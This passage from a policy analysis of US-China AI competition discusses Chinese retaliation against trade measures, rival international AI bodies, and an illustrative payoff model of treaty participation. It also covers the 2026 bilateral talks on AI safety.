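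The commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), called the October controls a legitimate refinement of its export system and pointed to the metals' military uses. The US reaction suggests that the controls also put pressure on Washington. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the controls, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November (*The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters*, 2025). The US suspension gave Beijing good reason to conclude that retaliation works.

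The Chinese government has responded less forcefully to smaller measures. In June 2026, after the United States added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", China's Ministry of Commerce restricted exports to 10 American entities and took action against 46 American companies in government procurement (MOFCOM, 2026). In August the ministry described its countermeasures as generally restrained but warned of more if the United States went further, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service.

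The ministry has also threatened to retaliate over AI. In July MOFCOM called American accusations of distillation "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused China substantive harm. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes a September promise of "resolute countermeasures". A conditional ban on a few hundred million dollars of sales might provoke only a modest response. But the members could not count on this, and a few weeks without magnets could cost their manufacturers far more than the ban would cost China.

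Beijing could instead withhold the models. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The October draft was milder. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, which may help explain the exception for hosted access.

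A separate rule already requires companies to register certain transfers of technology abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by 22 October. Researchers at Chinese laboratories were still asking whether the export controls would apply to models running on foreign companies' servers. This affects Moonshot because its proposed deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google depend on such servers.

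If Beijing did stop developers from offering their best models abroad, a foreign ban would have no further effect, and the coalition would lose its influence over the developers. Airbnb and other users would lose access to new versions. But keeping the most dangerous weights off the internet would also give many safety advocates something they want, even if Beijing did it to protect Chinese technology.

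### A rival group of countries

China has begun to build its own AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a Shanghai conference a year later. Asia Times reports partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, which is probably the same group without China. The organisation's headquarters would tentatively be in Shanghai.

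At a United Nations summit in Geneva that month, a Chinese state research academy also launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models, which could lead to a second set of safety certificates. If the coalition's members recognised certificates based on equally thorough tests, Beijing could join on terms it had helped to write. If they refused, Chinese developers could offer countries outside the coalition certified models that its members had banned.

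The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much lost trade the new organisation could replace. Its 29 members help Chinese developers only to the extent that they buy what the coalition would have bought. MiniMax, for one, depends heavily on customers in the United States and Singapore. The organisation may still attract members, because many governments want help with AI more than they want safety rules. In consultations before the United Nations held its first AI governance dialogue in July, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety.

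American conduct has made a rival group more attractive. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users.

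Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the order treated allies as adversaries and would push them to develop their own AI. He quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, who called the order "another wake-up call". He counts 46 countries with publicly funded AI projects, though many of these projects must have started before June.

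However, on 25 and 26 June, two weeks after the order, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and seven other partners joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. They evidently still wanted American technology. The order is more likely to reduce what allies will give up for that technology than to end their cooperation. A country considering whether to ban cheap Chinese models in return for access to American ones now knows that Washington can cut off that access without warning.

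### When winning the race matters more than trade

Besides commercial losses, a government that sees frontier AI as a source of military power has to consider who will win the race to build it and whether the race will end in a catastrophe for everyone.

Suppose a government values winning the race at V and losing it at −V, and puts its chance of winning at w. A catastrophe would cost it D. The chance of one is x if the race continues and y if both powers stop racing under a treaty. Joining may also leave the country stuck behind its rival or exposed to secret cheating, at an expected cost of B. Staying out costs it T in lost trade. The government does better by joining when

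(x − y)D + T ≥ (1 − x)(2w − 1)V + B.

The left-hand side is the value to a country of a safer world plus the trade it keeps, and the right-hand side is its expected gain from racing plus the treaty's effect on its position. Let V be 100, D be 500, x be 10 per cent and y be 2 per cent. A country that puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent expects 4 from racing and −10 from an agreement between equals (B = 0), so it would join only if staying out meant losing at least 14 in trade.

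Now suppose China puts its own chance at 30 per cent. The table shows its payoffs under several kinds of agreement, before any trade losses.

| Agreement, as Beijing sees it | Stays out | Joins | Lost trade needed to change its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers stop racing as equals | −86 | −10 | None |
| Both stop, but China is stuck behind (B = 80) | −86 | −90 | 4 |
| China stops and the United States races on | −86 | −132 | 46 |
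| Both race on, with tests that slow China slightly | −86 | −87.8 | 1.8 |

(In the third row, China is sure to lose the race, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 8 per cent. In the last row, testing lowers China's chance of winning by one percentage point and does nothing for safety.)

The country that is behind has more reason to want an agreement, provided it is one that treats both sides equally. This fits the two governments' public positions fairly well. Xi calls for cooperation, while Trump rejected combining the two countries' AI efforts because "when you’re leading, you don’t open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). But Chinese commentators doubt that an agreement would treat both sides equally. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses the United States of seeking rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.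 A Global Times commentary says Washington wants to prolong its lead as long as possible.

Lost trade can change China's decision when it is already close, as in the second and last rows, but the loss would probably be small. Losing $1 billion a year in AI sales, several times what MiniMax and Zhipu together earned in the first half of 2026, would cost China about 0.005 per cent of its national income. This might be enough to win a commitment to test models before release, which is a small burden and would let China keep competing. It would hardly persuade Beijing to stop developing more capable models, especially if the United States continued. A ban that also covered goods made with uncertified AI could threaten a large part of China's exports, which exceed $3.5 trillion a year, but it would be harder to enforce and would risk much heavier retaliation.

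If an accident convinced Beijing that the chance of catastrophe was 15 per cent instead of 10, staying out would be worth −109 to China, and it would join even an agreement that left it stuck behind. Trustworthy information about accidents and test results could therefore do more than a larger trade penalty to persuade China to join. These numbers are only illustrative, and no government calculates this precisely.

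### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made a modest start on exchanging such information. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from groups outside government control. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

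Later that week, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Trump told reporters the next day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

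In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

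When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for joint work to prevent AI security risks. Trump opposed any global regulation that could stifle the technology. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism. The Chinese government therefore could not have joined a binding regime with the United States even if it had wanted to, because none was on offer.

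Trade pressure could damage even these limited talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want them to remain an exchange between technical experts, separate from export controls. They warn that if the US used the talks to press China to give up open-source models, Beijing would suspect it of trying to hold back China's AI industry. China has suspended talks with the US over other disputes before. It suspended climate and military talks in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

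The record of 2026 is less discouraging. Despite the dispute over distillation in early September, the two governments agreed on the incident channel later that month. Beijing also has something to gain from good relations. After the May summit, CSIS, an American research institute, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that China wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. The possibility of further restrictions may have helped to keep China talking, though nothing suggests that it led China to make a safety commitment.

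Keeping trade and safety apart may be unrealistic. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai note that trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks. They expect the talks to focus more on export controls and model governance, and they see the trade teams' frequent contact as a practical advantage. Chen Xia is more pessimistic. He expects the clauses on risk to be "toothless" because Washington will not compromise on access to technology, which he says is what China truly cares about.

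The two views imply different uses of trade. Negotiators who already discuss tariffs and chips could also discuss which tests to require for market access, and Beijing might accept such terms if Washington applied them to American developers too. A ban announced before those discussions would more likely confirm the suspicion that safety is a pretext. Relaxing chip controls in return for mandatory testing would address Chen's complaint, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power, and many in Congress want tighter controls.
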